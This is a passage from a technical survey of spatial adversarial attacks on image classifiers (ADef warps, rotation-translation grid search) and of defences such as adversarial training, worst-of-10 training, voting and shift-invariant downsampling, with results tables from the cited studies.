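By the chain rule, the derivative vector d(p) in a greyscale picture is the sensitivity of the score gap to the value of pixel p multiplied by the image gradient at p. If two pixels have equal sensitivity, but one lies on an edge with a gradient of 0.5 and the other in an area with a gradient of 0.01, ADef moves the edge pixel fifty times as far.

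The vector also lies along the image gradient, so before smoothing, ADef moves pixels across an edge and never along it. Edges barely move where the network's sensitivity is close to zero. The Gaussian filter then spreads the displacement from the more sensitive edges into the areas beside them.

### Results on ImageNet

Alaifari and colleagues used ADef to attack every picture in the ImageNet validation set that the target network had labelled correctly. With displacements limited to 3 pixels, ADef succeeded on 98.94% of pictures against Inception-v3 and 99.78% against ResNet-101, after about four steps on average. In the successful attacks, the largest displacement averaged 0.598 pixels for Inception-v3 and 0.556 for ResNet-101, about a fifth of the limit.

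Three pixels is 1% of the width of Inception-v3's input but 11% of an MNIST digit's. Even so, fooling undefended MNIST networks took larger displacements than fooling ImageNet networks, averaging 1.1 to 1.2 pixels. Alaifari and colleagues concluded that ImageNet classifiers are much more vulnerable to deformation.

Part of the difference may come from the labels. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, and the attack targeted only the second most likely class. One of Alberti's examples changes the label from "ptarmigan" to "partridge", with a largest change in pixel value of only 0.027. Less similar targets require larger displacements. Changing the label of a fig photograph to "grocery store" took a largest displacement of 0.9 pixels, while changing it to "gazelle" took 2.6. Similarly, Alaifari and colleagues changed the label of a handwritten 9 to 4 with a displacement of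 0.57 pixels and to 1 with 2.53.

### Wider smoothing and the 3-pixel limit

Alaifari and colleagues repeated the Inception-v3 experiment with filters of different widths. In the table, σ is the filter's standard deviation in pixels, and the averages cover successful attacks only.

| σ | Success rate | Average largest displacement | Average largest change in pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 pixels | 0.16 |
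| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 pixels | 0.26 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 pixels | 0.31 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 pixels | 0.37 |

A wide filter averages derivative vectors that point in different directions, so many cancel. The remaining field has less effect per pixel of movement, so it has to move pixels farther to change the label. Since ADef normally continues until the label changes, most of the failures at σ = 8 are probably warps that changed the label but exceeded the limit. The averages in the table exclude those warps, so they understate the growth in displacement.

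Alaifari and colleagues call the limit "conservative" for smooth fields on large pictures, meaning that it probably undercounts successful attacks. A displacement of more than 3 pixels can be hard to see when a wide area moves together. One of their examples, a photograph of a recreational vehicle, counts as a failure at σ = 8 only because its field exceeded the limit. So 67.54% is the success rate within 3 pixels, and a limit based on visibility might give a higher figure. The table still shows that ADef gets some of its power from local, uneven movement, because the success rate was highest with no smoothing.

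### Training against noise and against ADef

For the adversarial-training experiment, Alaifari and colleagues used two small convolutional networks for MNIST, MNIST-A and MNIST-B. They trained one copy of each on PGD noise and another on ADef warps, then attacked all four. The PGD attack ran for 40 steps with a perturbation limit of 0.3. For ADef, they kept the 3-pixel limit and used a narrow filter with σ = 0.5.

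| Trained against | Network | Clean accuracy | ADef success rate | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | MNIST-A | 98.36% | 6.67% | 5.81% |
| PGD | MNIST-B | 98.74% | 20.35% | 5.84% |
| ADef | MNIST-A | 98.95% | 54.16% | 100% |
| ADef | MNIST-B | 98.79% | 45.07% | 100% |

When the networks had no adversarial training, ADef succeeded on 99.85% of images against MNIST-A and 99.51% against MNIST-B. Training on pixel noise cut those rates to 6.67% and 20.35%, for robust accuracies of about 92% and 79%. Training on ADef images left roughly half the images vulnerable to ADef and gave no protection against noise.

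These results show that networks trained on pixel noise do not always fail under warps. stAdv had a higher success rate on PGD-trained MNIST networks, 28% to 50%, but it had no limit on displacement. ADef succeeded three times as often on MNIST-B as on MNIST-A, and Alaifari and colleagues describe only the PGD-trained MNIST-A as truly robust to the attack.

The derivation suggests why noise training can help. The overall length of an ADef step (the square root of its summed squared displacements) is the size of the score gap divided by the overall length of d. Every vector in d contains the network's sensitivity to a pixel value, so if training halves all those sensitivities and leaves the gap unchanged, the attacker has to move the pixels twice as far. *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients* (Xia and Li, 2020) proves a related bound. The gradient of the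 loss with respect to the flow field is at most a constant times its gradient with respect to the pixel values. This bound covers only first-order effects, so it gives no guarantee for displacements of a pixel or more.

MNIST is also an unusually favourable case. With a budget of 0.3, a black-to-white edge one pixel wide can move by 0.3 pixels before the change exceeds the noise that the network trained on. With the budget of 4/255 common on ImageNet, the same edge can move by only about 1/64 of a pixel. The table is therefore weak evidence about photographs, and Alaifari and colleagues wrote that the result would need similar tests on ImageNet to be more conclusive.

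It is also unclear from the table whether noise is a better training attack than warps, because the two attacks used in training differ in strength. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, while ADef stops at the decision boundary or just past it, so networks trained on ADef were exposed only to mild attacks. If only two labels are in contention, the correct label still has a probability of nearly one half where ADef stops, and the usual training loss is about 0.7. The loss is 4.6 for a picture on which PGD has pushed the probability of the correct label down to 1%.

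In some of ADef's successes, the classifier's mistake may also be reasonable. Alaifari and colleagues noticed features of the new class in a few of the warped digits, such as a 4 whose top had curved towards a 9. Where ADef fails, a better search might still find a harmful warp, because ADef follows a linear approximation. Only a proof covering every allowed flow field could rule that out.

### A stronger inner attack reverses the ranking

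Xia and Li trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a warp attack built like PGD. It takes seven steps to raise the loss and keeps the flow field within a budget of 0.01. This budget is about a sixth of a pixel if image coordinates run from −1 to 1, as in PyTorch's standard warping function. They compared this training with training on PGD noise at 8/255, then attacked the networks with four kinds of warp. Single-step and 20-step attacks used the same flow budget, while a version of stAdv and a gradient-free evolutionary search used a penalty instead. The table gives robust accuracy for a VGG-11 network.

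| Training | Clean | Single-step | 20-step | stAdv | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 38.5% | 10.5% | 18.2% | 6.2% |
| PGD noise | 80.8% | 64.6% | 60.1% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Warps | 82.8% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 48.6% | 57.7% |
| Flow-gradient penalty | 80.7% | 64.1% | 60.5% | 68.9% | 58.9% |
| Warps and penalty | 82.7% | 70.6% | 68.1% | 74.6% | 61.7% |

Warp training protected networks better than noise training against all four attacks, and also did so on a ResNet-18 and on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset. This reverses the MNIST ranking. The stronger inner attack is a likely reason, although the dataset, networks and budgets also changed.

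Noise training still gave most of the protection that warp training did. Against the 20-step attack it raised accuracy from 10.5% to 60.1%, and warp training added only another six points. Accuracy also rose under the gradient-free search, which suggests that noise training did more than give the attacker misleading gradients. Aydin and colleagues found a similar benefit with their version of stAdv, which fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 97.3% of pictures and a PGD-trained one on 27%.

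The penalty in the last two rows, which Xia and Li propose as a defence, adds to the training loss the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the flow field. This discourages the kind of sensitivity that ADef exploits. Used alone, the penalty matched noise training against the two budgeted attacks and did far better against the other two. Xia and Li think that warp training partly overfits to the multi-step attack it uses, whereas the penalty does not depend on any particular attack.

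### Later uses of ADef

*Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2021) used ADef to test a defence that estimates a rotation, scaling and shift for each picture and applies them before classification. On CIFAR-100, ADef cut an undefended ResNet-56's accuracy from 71.08% to 9.88%. The defence raised accuracy on the same pictures to 61.76%. When Li and colleagues recomputed the attack with full knowledge of the defence, accuracy fell to 11.06%, so almost all the apparent protection came from testing on warps designed for a different system.

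Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, ran ADef on classifiers of house numbers. A network trained with weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, degraded more gradually as the allowed displacement grew than one trained without it. Weight decay can therefore provide some resistance to ADef without adversarial training, although in this experiment clean accuracy was 90% with it and 94% without.

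Alaifari and colleagues asked for a test of direct ADef attacks on L∞-trained ImageNet networks, but none seems to have appeared. Li and colleagues used stAdv for their ImageNet comparison. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes ADef in a comparison on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, but focuses mainly on transfer between networks rather than direct attack.

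## Searching a grid of rotations and translations

stAdv and ADef both follow gradients to choose thousands of displacements. The rotation-translation attack of Engstrom and colleagues, which they first posted in 2017, has only three parameters. On CIFAR-10, a brute-force search through hundreds of combinations cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.8%, far lower than gradients did, and a network trained on pixel noise did little better.

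### Three parameters, three searches

The attacker rotates the picture about its centre by an angle θ, then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically. With positions measured from the centre, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u' = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,
v' = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Bilinear interpolation supplies the new pixel values, and black fills any part of the frame that the image no longer covers. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack can rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in either direction. On ImageNet, where images are 299 pixels wide, the rotation limit is the same and the shift limit is 24 pixels.

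Engstrom and colleagues searched this space in three ways. Their gradient attack starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter range, in the direction that raises the loss. Worst-of-10 draws ten random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss. Grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all. On CIFAR-10, the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart and the angles are 2 degrees apart.

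The grid includes the unaltered picture, so a network counts as correct on a picture only if it classifies the original and all 774 altered versions correctly. Pixel noise can't be searched this way because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and trying just two settings for each would take 2^3072 evaluations.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each search, with a single random transformation for comparison.

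| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid, 775 combinations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On the two photograph datasets, 200 gradient steps did no more damage than one random transformation. Since the gradient attack starts from a random transformation, the steps added almost nothing there. They did help on MNIST, but ten random transformations still worked better.

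### Why gradients get stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the rotation angle and the sideways shift. These loss surfaces have many peaks, but most are too low to change the predicted label. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. An ImageNet network may also be wrong at one angle, right a few degrees further on, and then wrong again.

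Suppose the loss for a photograph has a small peak at a rotation of 5 degrees, then stays low until 20 and rises past the point of misclassification at 23. A gradient attack that starts at 3 degrees climbs to 5 and stops, because every small change from there lowers the loss. The grid search tests 22 and 24 degrees regardless of the loss at smaller angles.

The loss also has peaks under pixel noise, but researchers have found that PGD reaches about the same loss from different starting points, so it rarely matters which peak the attack climbs. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that rotations and translations behave differently because they have so few parameters. With three parameters, a point is a local peak if the loss falls in all three dimensions, whereas with 3,072 the loss usually still rises in some direction. The success of stAdv, which adjusts thousands of numbers, fits this explanation.

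Gradients worked much better on a CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel noise, cutting its accuracy to 33.24%, compared with 58.33% under one random transformation. Worst-of-10 (19.38%) and the grid (6.02%) were still stronger. Noise training may smooth the loss surface enough for an attacker to climb further. A researcher who tested only with gradients would have ranked the two networks wrongly, because the ordinary one kept 63% accuracy and the noise-trained one only 33%.

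### Ten blind queries

Worst-of-10 needs no access to the network's weights. The attacker submits ten altered pictures, chosen in advance, and looks at the network's answers. Other black-box attacks usually need many more queries because they use each answer to decide what to try next. A service that limits queries might not detect an attack that uses only ten. Taking ten photographs with the camera held slightly differently could have a similar effect, although real camera movement also changes the perspective and the lighting.

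Some pictures are also much easier to attack than others. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 61% chance of surviving a random transformation, under 1% (0.61^10) would survive ten, but 20% did. Engstrom and colleagues counted how many grid points fool the network on each picture. For most pictures only a few do, but for a sizeable minority at least 20% do. If 20% of transformations are harmful, ten random draws have an 89% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 10% if only 1% are harmful. Worst-of-10 therefore usually finds a harmful transformation for pictures that have many, and the grid search also finds one for most of the remaining pictures.

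One random transformation lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93% to 61%, so some of these errors could occur without an attacker, for example when an ordinary user holds a camera at an angle.

### How close the grid comes to the worst case

A harmful transformation can lie between grid points, so true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the table shows. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml also found grid search to be a stronger attack than gradient-based methods in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019). When they refined the grid to 7,500 transformations, accuracy fell only slightly further.

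The ImageNet grid is coarser, with 12 pixels between neighbouring shifts. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a guided search called GeoRobust. It treats the allowed parameters as a box, tests the centre, cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides and tests the new centres. It then keeps dividing the boxes that could still contain a transformation worse for the classifier, either because the classifier did badly at their centres or because they are large and mostly unexplored. Every box gets divided eventually, so the search can't stay trapped at a local peak as a gradient-based search can. However, the number of tests it may need still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

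Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with grid search and random draws on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 74% clean accuracy, allowing rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and 10% scaling. With all three combined, GeoRobust and the grid both cut accuracy to 46%, and random draws cut it to 49%. With shifts alone, GeoRobust cut accuracy to 57% and the grid to 59%, so the grid had missed a few harmful shifts. These gaps are small compared with the gap between gradient attacks and grid search on CIFAR-10. For three or four parameters, trying enough points seems to matter more than how they are chosen.

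### Networks trained on pixel noise

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same grid on L∞-trained networks similar to those of Mądry and colleagues. They also ran grids of shifts alone and rotations alone.

| Network | Clean | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
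| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |

On MNIST, noise training made the network far more vulnerable to shifts. Accuracy under shifts alone fell from 90% to 34%, while accuracy under rotations alone barely changed. On CIFAR-10, noise training made little difference. Because the L∞-trained network has lower clean accuracy, it is fairer to compare the share of correctly labelled pictures that each network still labels correctly under attack. Under shifts, that share is 71% for the ordinary network and 74% for the L∞-trained one. The corresponding shares are 27% and 26% under rotations, and 3% and 7.5% under both together.

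The MNIST result seems to conflict with the ADef experiment, in which PGD-trained MNIST networks kept about 92% and 79% accuracy against warps of up to 3 pixels. Most of the shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' grid move pixels by 3 pixels or less, so ADef's limit would have allowed them. The two groups used different networks, and the largest diagonal shifts exceed ADef's limit, but ADef's linear steps probably still tend to miss plain shifts. The low ADef success rates on those networks therefore don't show that they withstand every 3-pixel warp.

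Engstrom and colleagues did not test an L∞-trained ImageNet network, but Wang and colleagues included one adversarially trained Inception-v3 among the 18 ImageNet classifiers they tested. The training made almost no difference to accuracy under their combination of rotation, shift and scaling. The adversarially trained network kept 30.6% accuracy, against 28.2% for the ordinary version, and its clean accuracy was also 1.4 points higher.

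An attacker can also combine noise with transformations. Engstrom and colleagues added PGD noise to pictures that they had already rotated and shifted, at a range of noise budgets, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly add up. If noise alone lowers accuracy by 20 points and a transformation alone lowers it by 30, both together lower it by about 50. This suggests that the two attacks exploit largely separate weaknesses, because if they fooled the same pictures for the same reasons, combining them would do little more harm than the stronger one alone. A defender who cares about both therefore has to train for both. The additive pattern can only appear where there is accuracy left to lose, which rules out an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy the full grid has already reduced to 3%.

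### Cropping and black corners

Shifting or rotating a picture can push part of it out of the frame, so the network might fail only because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas before transforming it, so that nothing left the frame. They trained new networks on pictures with the same black border.

| Ordinary network | Clean | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
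|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cropped | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.81% | 83.38% | 12.44% | 6.55% |
| ImageNet, cropped | 75.96% | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.60% | 28.03% | 23.81% | 15.38% |

The objection partly holds for shifts on CIFAR-10, which lowered accuracy by 26 points with cropping and only 8 without it, but it fails for rotations and for the full attack. On ImageNet, accuracy under the full grid was half as high on the black canvas as with cropping. Because the canvas networks learned from different pictures, the difference between the rows does not isolate the effect of cropping, but missing content cannot explain accuracies of 6.55% and 15.38%. Yang and colleagues interpret the experiment the same way.

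The black corners might also confuse the network. Engstrom and colleagues replaced them with a mirror image of the picture's own edge and attacked the ordinary CIFAR-10 network again. Its accuracy under one random transformation rose from 60.76% to 66.42%, but under the grid it fell from 8.08% to 5.37%. (The 8.08% is for black corners and should match the 2.80% in the main results, since the set-up is supposedly the same. The discrepancy is larger than the effect of the mirror.)

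The way the corners were filled mattered more for networks trained on rotated and shifted pictures. A network trained with black corners kept 59.87% accuracy against the grid with black corners and 40.55% with mirrored ones. One trained with mirrored corners kept 41.46% with black corners and 53.95% with mirrored ones. A network trained on both kinds kept 56.95% with black corners and 52.60% with mirrored ones. Some of what these networks learned about rotation evidently depended on how the corners were filled.

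### Whether 30 degrees is small

A photograph turned by 30 degrees looks obviously tilted, so it may not count as a small change in the sense of the earlier sections. Rotations account for most of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the network kept 25% accuracy with rotations alone and 66% with shifts alone. But shifts of at most 3 pixels, which are hard to call large, still fooled the network on 29% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. The corresponding figure on ImageNet was 20%.

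Shifts and rotations also cause more errors when combined. If surviving the shifts and surviving the rotations were independent, about 18% of all CIFAR-10 pictures would survive both. Only 2.8% survived the grid, because it also contains combinations that cause an error when neither the shift nor the rotation does so alone.

The ordinary networks were failing on pictures that could still be classified, even after rotations of 30 degrees. The best of the networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained on transformed pictures kept 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST against the worst rotation in the grid.

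Later experiments used much smaller changes. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) scaled ImageNet pictures to 256 pixels and took 224-pixel crops, moving the crop to imitate a slight turn of the camera. New scenery enters on one side as old scenery leaves on the other, so no black border appears. The experiments used only pictures whose object stays fully in view. For a ResNet-50, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the label on 13.6% of pictures, and at least one shift of up to nine pixels changed it on 30.2%. The rates for DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision transformer, were lower, at 6.6% and 15.8%. A single random one-pixel shift changed the label on 5.5% of pictures for the ResNet-50 and 2.4% for DINOv2, less than half the rate for the worst one-pixel shift.

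In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested ImageNet transformers on a grid of 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction. The shifts were cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge and none were lost. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for a small network and from 82.0% to 70.9% for a larger one. To address this, they redesigned the network to be shift-equivariant.

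### Random augmentation and worst-of-10 training

The obvious defence is data augmentation. Each time the network trains on a picture, the program first applies a random rotation and shift from the range the attacker may use. Engstrom and colleagues tried this with that range and with a wider one of 40 degrees and about 13% of the picture's width.

They also adapted the min-max formula of adversarial training, with transformations in place of noise:

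min over θ of E[ max over t in {t₁, …, t₁₀} of L(θ, T(x, t), y) ].

In this formula, θ again stands for the network's weights, and T(x, t) is the picture x after the transformation t. For every training picture, the worst-of-10 method draws ten random transformations, runs the network on all ten results and trains only on the one with the highest loss. A full grid search here would make training hundreds of times slower, and a gradient-based search doesn't find transformations with high enough loss. Worst-of-10 needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each in ordinary training, so training takes about six times as long.

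The table shows accuracy on unmodified images, under the grid search, and under the grid search with voting, an additional defence applied at test time.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | CIFAR-10 grid, voting | ImageNet clean | ImageNet grid | ImageNet grid, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 2.80% | 7.85% | 75.96% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| Random, 30° | 90.02% | 58.90% | 69.65% | 65.96% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
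| Random, 40° | 88.83% | 61.69% | 76.54% | 66.19% | 33.86% | 46.98% |
| Worst-of-10, 30° | 91.34% | 69.17% | 77.33% | 76.14% | 52.76% | 56.45% |
| Worst-of-10, 40° | 91.00% | 71.15% | 81.52% | 74.64% | 50.23% | 56.23% |

Random augmentation was enough for MNIST, where it raised accuracy under the grid search from 26% to 96%. It also helped a great deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised accuracy under the grid search by less than three. The augmented ImageNet network's accuracy on random transformations rose from 63% to 69%, so it had learned to handle typical rotations and shifts but not the worst ones.

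Worst-of-10 training addresses this by focusing on the cases that the network still gets wrong. Once a network can correctly classify most transformed versions of a picture, a random version usually has a low loss and changes the network little, while the worst of ten is more likely to have a high loss. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under the grid search by about 20 points over random augmentation, and clean accuracy was as high as in ordinary training.

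Engstrom and colleagues expect that a better search during training would help further. They note that worst-of-10 training seems to work better than the fine-tuning in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, which used transformations found by following gradients. They attribute the difference to the same problem with local peaks. Later researchers have extended this kind of training with penalties for inconsistent answers.

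### Voting over transformed copies

Voting leaves the network unchanged. The program makes several copies of each incoming picture, randomly rotates them by up to 15 degrees and shifts them by up to 5% of the picture's width, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The attacker has looked for one combination of rotation and shift that causes an error. If most nearby combinations are harmless, the random changes make the network label most copies correctly, but voting can't help if the network fails on all the nearby combinations. The network must run once for each copy, so the computation per answer grows with the number of votes.

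Voting is a weak defence on its own. It raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the grid search from about 3% to 8%, but cut its clean accuracy from 93% to 80%, because the copies are rotated pictures that the network handles badly. On MNIST, voting lowered the ordinary network's accuracy under the grid search from 26% to 19%.

Voting works well with networks trained on transformed pictures. The best combination reached 81.52% accuracy under the grid search on CIFAR-10 and 56.45% on ImageNet, up from 2.80% and 31.42% with no defence. Voting also raised the clean accuracy of the augmented ImageNet network from 65.96% to 72.44%. That network had trained almost entirely on tilted and shifted pictures, so transforming an upright picture made it more like the training data.

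If an attacker turns a picture by 30 degrees, the network may vote on copies turned by up to 45 degrees. This is probably why the wider training range gave the best CIFAR-10 result with voting. On ImageNet, the two ranges gave equal results.

Shifman and Weiss propose a different test-time defence. Their program scores every possible crop of a picture with a fixed formula and gives the network only the highest-scoring crop. The formula has to pick the same piece of the scene before and after a shift, but it doesn't have to find the object, and one of their two versions uses a filter of random numbers. A one-pixel shift removes a strip of candidate crops on one side and adds a strip on the other, so the choice changes only when the highest-scoring crop lies in one of those strips. With this defence, the share of pictures on which some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label fell from 6.6% to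 1.3%, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The method runs the network once per picture, whereas voting runs it many times, but it covers only shifts, because a rotation changes the contents of every crop.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) later used transformed copies against pixel noise. Its defence applies small shifts to an attacked picture and combines the results. Rotations also made a ResNet-50 more robust, but they helped less than shifts at the stronger settings and took longer to compute, because every rotation requires interpolation.

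### Larger classifiers and vision-language models

The networks in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments were small by later standards. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that those with more parameters tended to withstand the combined attack better, and that depth seemed to help more than width. The accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 64.4% to 10.6%, while that of the most robust network, a large version of the BEiT transformer, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%.

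*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports similar tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The tests used eight sideways cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels and two rotations, 30 degrees left and right, on a canvas large enough to avoid cropping. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer under at least one shift on 19% of pictures and under at least one rotation on 15%. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 17% and 16%. These tests tried far fewer transformations than a grid of 775 combinations, so a fuller search would probably find more changes.

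A shift or rotation can change a model's answer without causing an error. The right answer to some questions in the test, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depends on which way the picture is turned, and a model may also change a wrong answer to a right one. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of change in correctness for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. Shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, while rotations turned 390 correct answers wrong and 262 wrong answers correct. At least one shift changed the model's answer on 16.8% of pictures, and at least one rotation did so on 16.6%. Because the gains and losses partly cancel out, the model's average accuracy falls much less than its consistency, but an attacker can still choose a shift or rotation that causes an error.

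In a related task, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether leading models can tell that two pictures show the same thing after one has been rotated or rescaled. Rotation was consistently the hardest change, and the models did much worse on sketches and written symbols than on photographs.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger vision-language models are more stable. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, rotating the picture changed the answer of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 30% of pictures and that of the 7-billion-parameter version on 17%. Wani and colleagues compared models of several sizes from three families and found that the larger ones were more accurate but no more stable.

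## Networks and training penalties designed for shifts and rotations

Small shifts alone fooled the ordinary convolutional networks tested by Engstrom and colleagues on many pictures, even though such networks have a reputation for ignoring shifts. The main cause is a routine step that shrinks the image inside the network. Some researchers have redesigned that step or built similar protection against rotations into the network. Others change the training loss instead.

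### Keeping every second value

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of its input. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the layer's output (its feature map) shifts by one pixel too, a property called shift equivariance. Many networks end by averaging each feature map over all positions, and a shift leaves this average unchanged because it only moves the values around. Apart from effects at the picture's borders, a network made only of such layers would be shift-invariant, meaning that its output would not change when the picture shifts.

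Real networks also downsample. To save memory and computation, several of their layers keep only every second value in each direction. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the effect with this row:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Max-pooling, a common operation, replaces each value with the larger of itself and its right-hand neighbour. If the row wraps around at the ends, the result is

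0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

Keeping every second value, starting with the first, leaves 0, 1, 0, 1, which average 0.5. If the original row shifts by one place, the layer keeps the other four values, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the average is 1. A shift of two places gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and the average is 0.5 again. The average therefore depends on whether the shift is odd or even.

Each layer that downsamples by a factor of two doubles the smallest shift that leaves the output unchanged, so after five such layers only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels leave it unchanged. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the combined downsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2, an ImageNet network, at 60. They therefore expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 (60 × 60) possible shifts.

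They also measured how often a one-pixel shift changes the label, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and one fixed shift per picture instead of a search. When they moved the crop by one pixel diagonally, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 changed their label on 5% to 14% of pictures. When they shrank each picture to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed on 11% to 29% of pictures.

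These networks had trained on random crops, so they had seen the same pictures at many offsets. Azulay and Weiss attribute the failure to how people take photographs. Most ImageNet pictures show the object near the centre at a typical size, and a network can fit them by learning to ignore shifts only in pictures of that kind. In their test, the label almost never changed on the pictures most similar to the training set, but changed on close to 30% of the least similar.

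A network without downsampling avoids this sensitivity to shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network of this kind on CIFAR-10, and it was fully shift-invariant and about 80% accurate, the same accuracy as its counterpart with downsampling. Large images would require too much computation.

### Blurring before downsampling

Zhang keeps the downsampling but blurs the feature map first. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the max-pooled row becomes

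0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75.

Keeping every second value now leaves either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two results are closer together than before, and both average 0.75. Signal-processing engineers call this use of blurring anti-aliasing. A sparse set of samples can represent only patterns that vary slowly, and blurring removes the faster patterns before they can distort the samples.

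On ImageNet, Zhang measured consistency, the chance that two random shifts of the same picture get the same label. Depending on the width of the filter, blurring raised a ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 points and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers raised consistency by only 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2. In a CIFAR-10 network trained without shifted pictures, the widest filter raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. When the network was trained on shifted pictures, blurring raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy on shifted test pictures from 93.8% to 93.2%.

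Blurring does not guarantee invariance, because a nonlinear operation usually follows it. The most common one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero, often after the layer has subtracted a constant. If the constant is 0.8, the two blurred results become 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, 0, 0, 0, and their averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example. When they tested Zhang's networks on shrunken pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

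### Choosing which values to keep

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) presents adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which keeps the candidate set of values with the largest L2 norm. In the max-pooled row, the sets are 0, 1, 0, 1 with a norm of √2 and 1, 1, 1, 1 with a norm of 2, so APS keeps the second. A one-place shift swaps the positions of the two sets but not their contents, so APS keeps the same four values. An image is sampled in two directions, so it has four candidate sets instead of two.

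Since the surviving values are identical up to a shift, they remain so after a ReLU. If the network ends by averaging over positions, its output is exactly the same for every cyclic (wrap-around) shift, except when norms tie, which affected at most 10 of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The guarantee holds even before training and for any kind of picture. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, consistency stayed at 100% with APS. It fell from 98% to 89% for the network with blurring and from 98% to 85% for the network trained on shifted pictures. The APS network labelled only 45% of the upside-down pictures correctly, despite its perfect consistency.

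When a camera turns, new scenery enters the frame, so the shift is not cyclic. Chaman and Dokmanić therefore also trained networks with ordinary zero padding and tested them on random crops of pictures with a 3-pixel black border. The table shows consistency for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and both table columns use shifts of up to 3 pixels.

| Downsampling | Cyclic shifts | Shifted crops |
|---|---|---|
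| Ordinary | 90.88% | 90.81% |
| Widest blur | 98.19% | 95.13% |
| APS | 100% | 95.12% |
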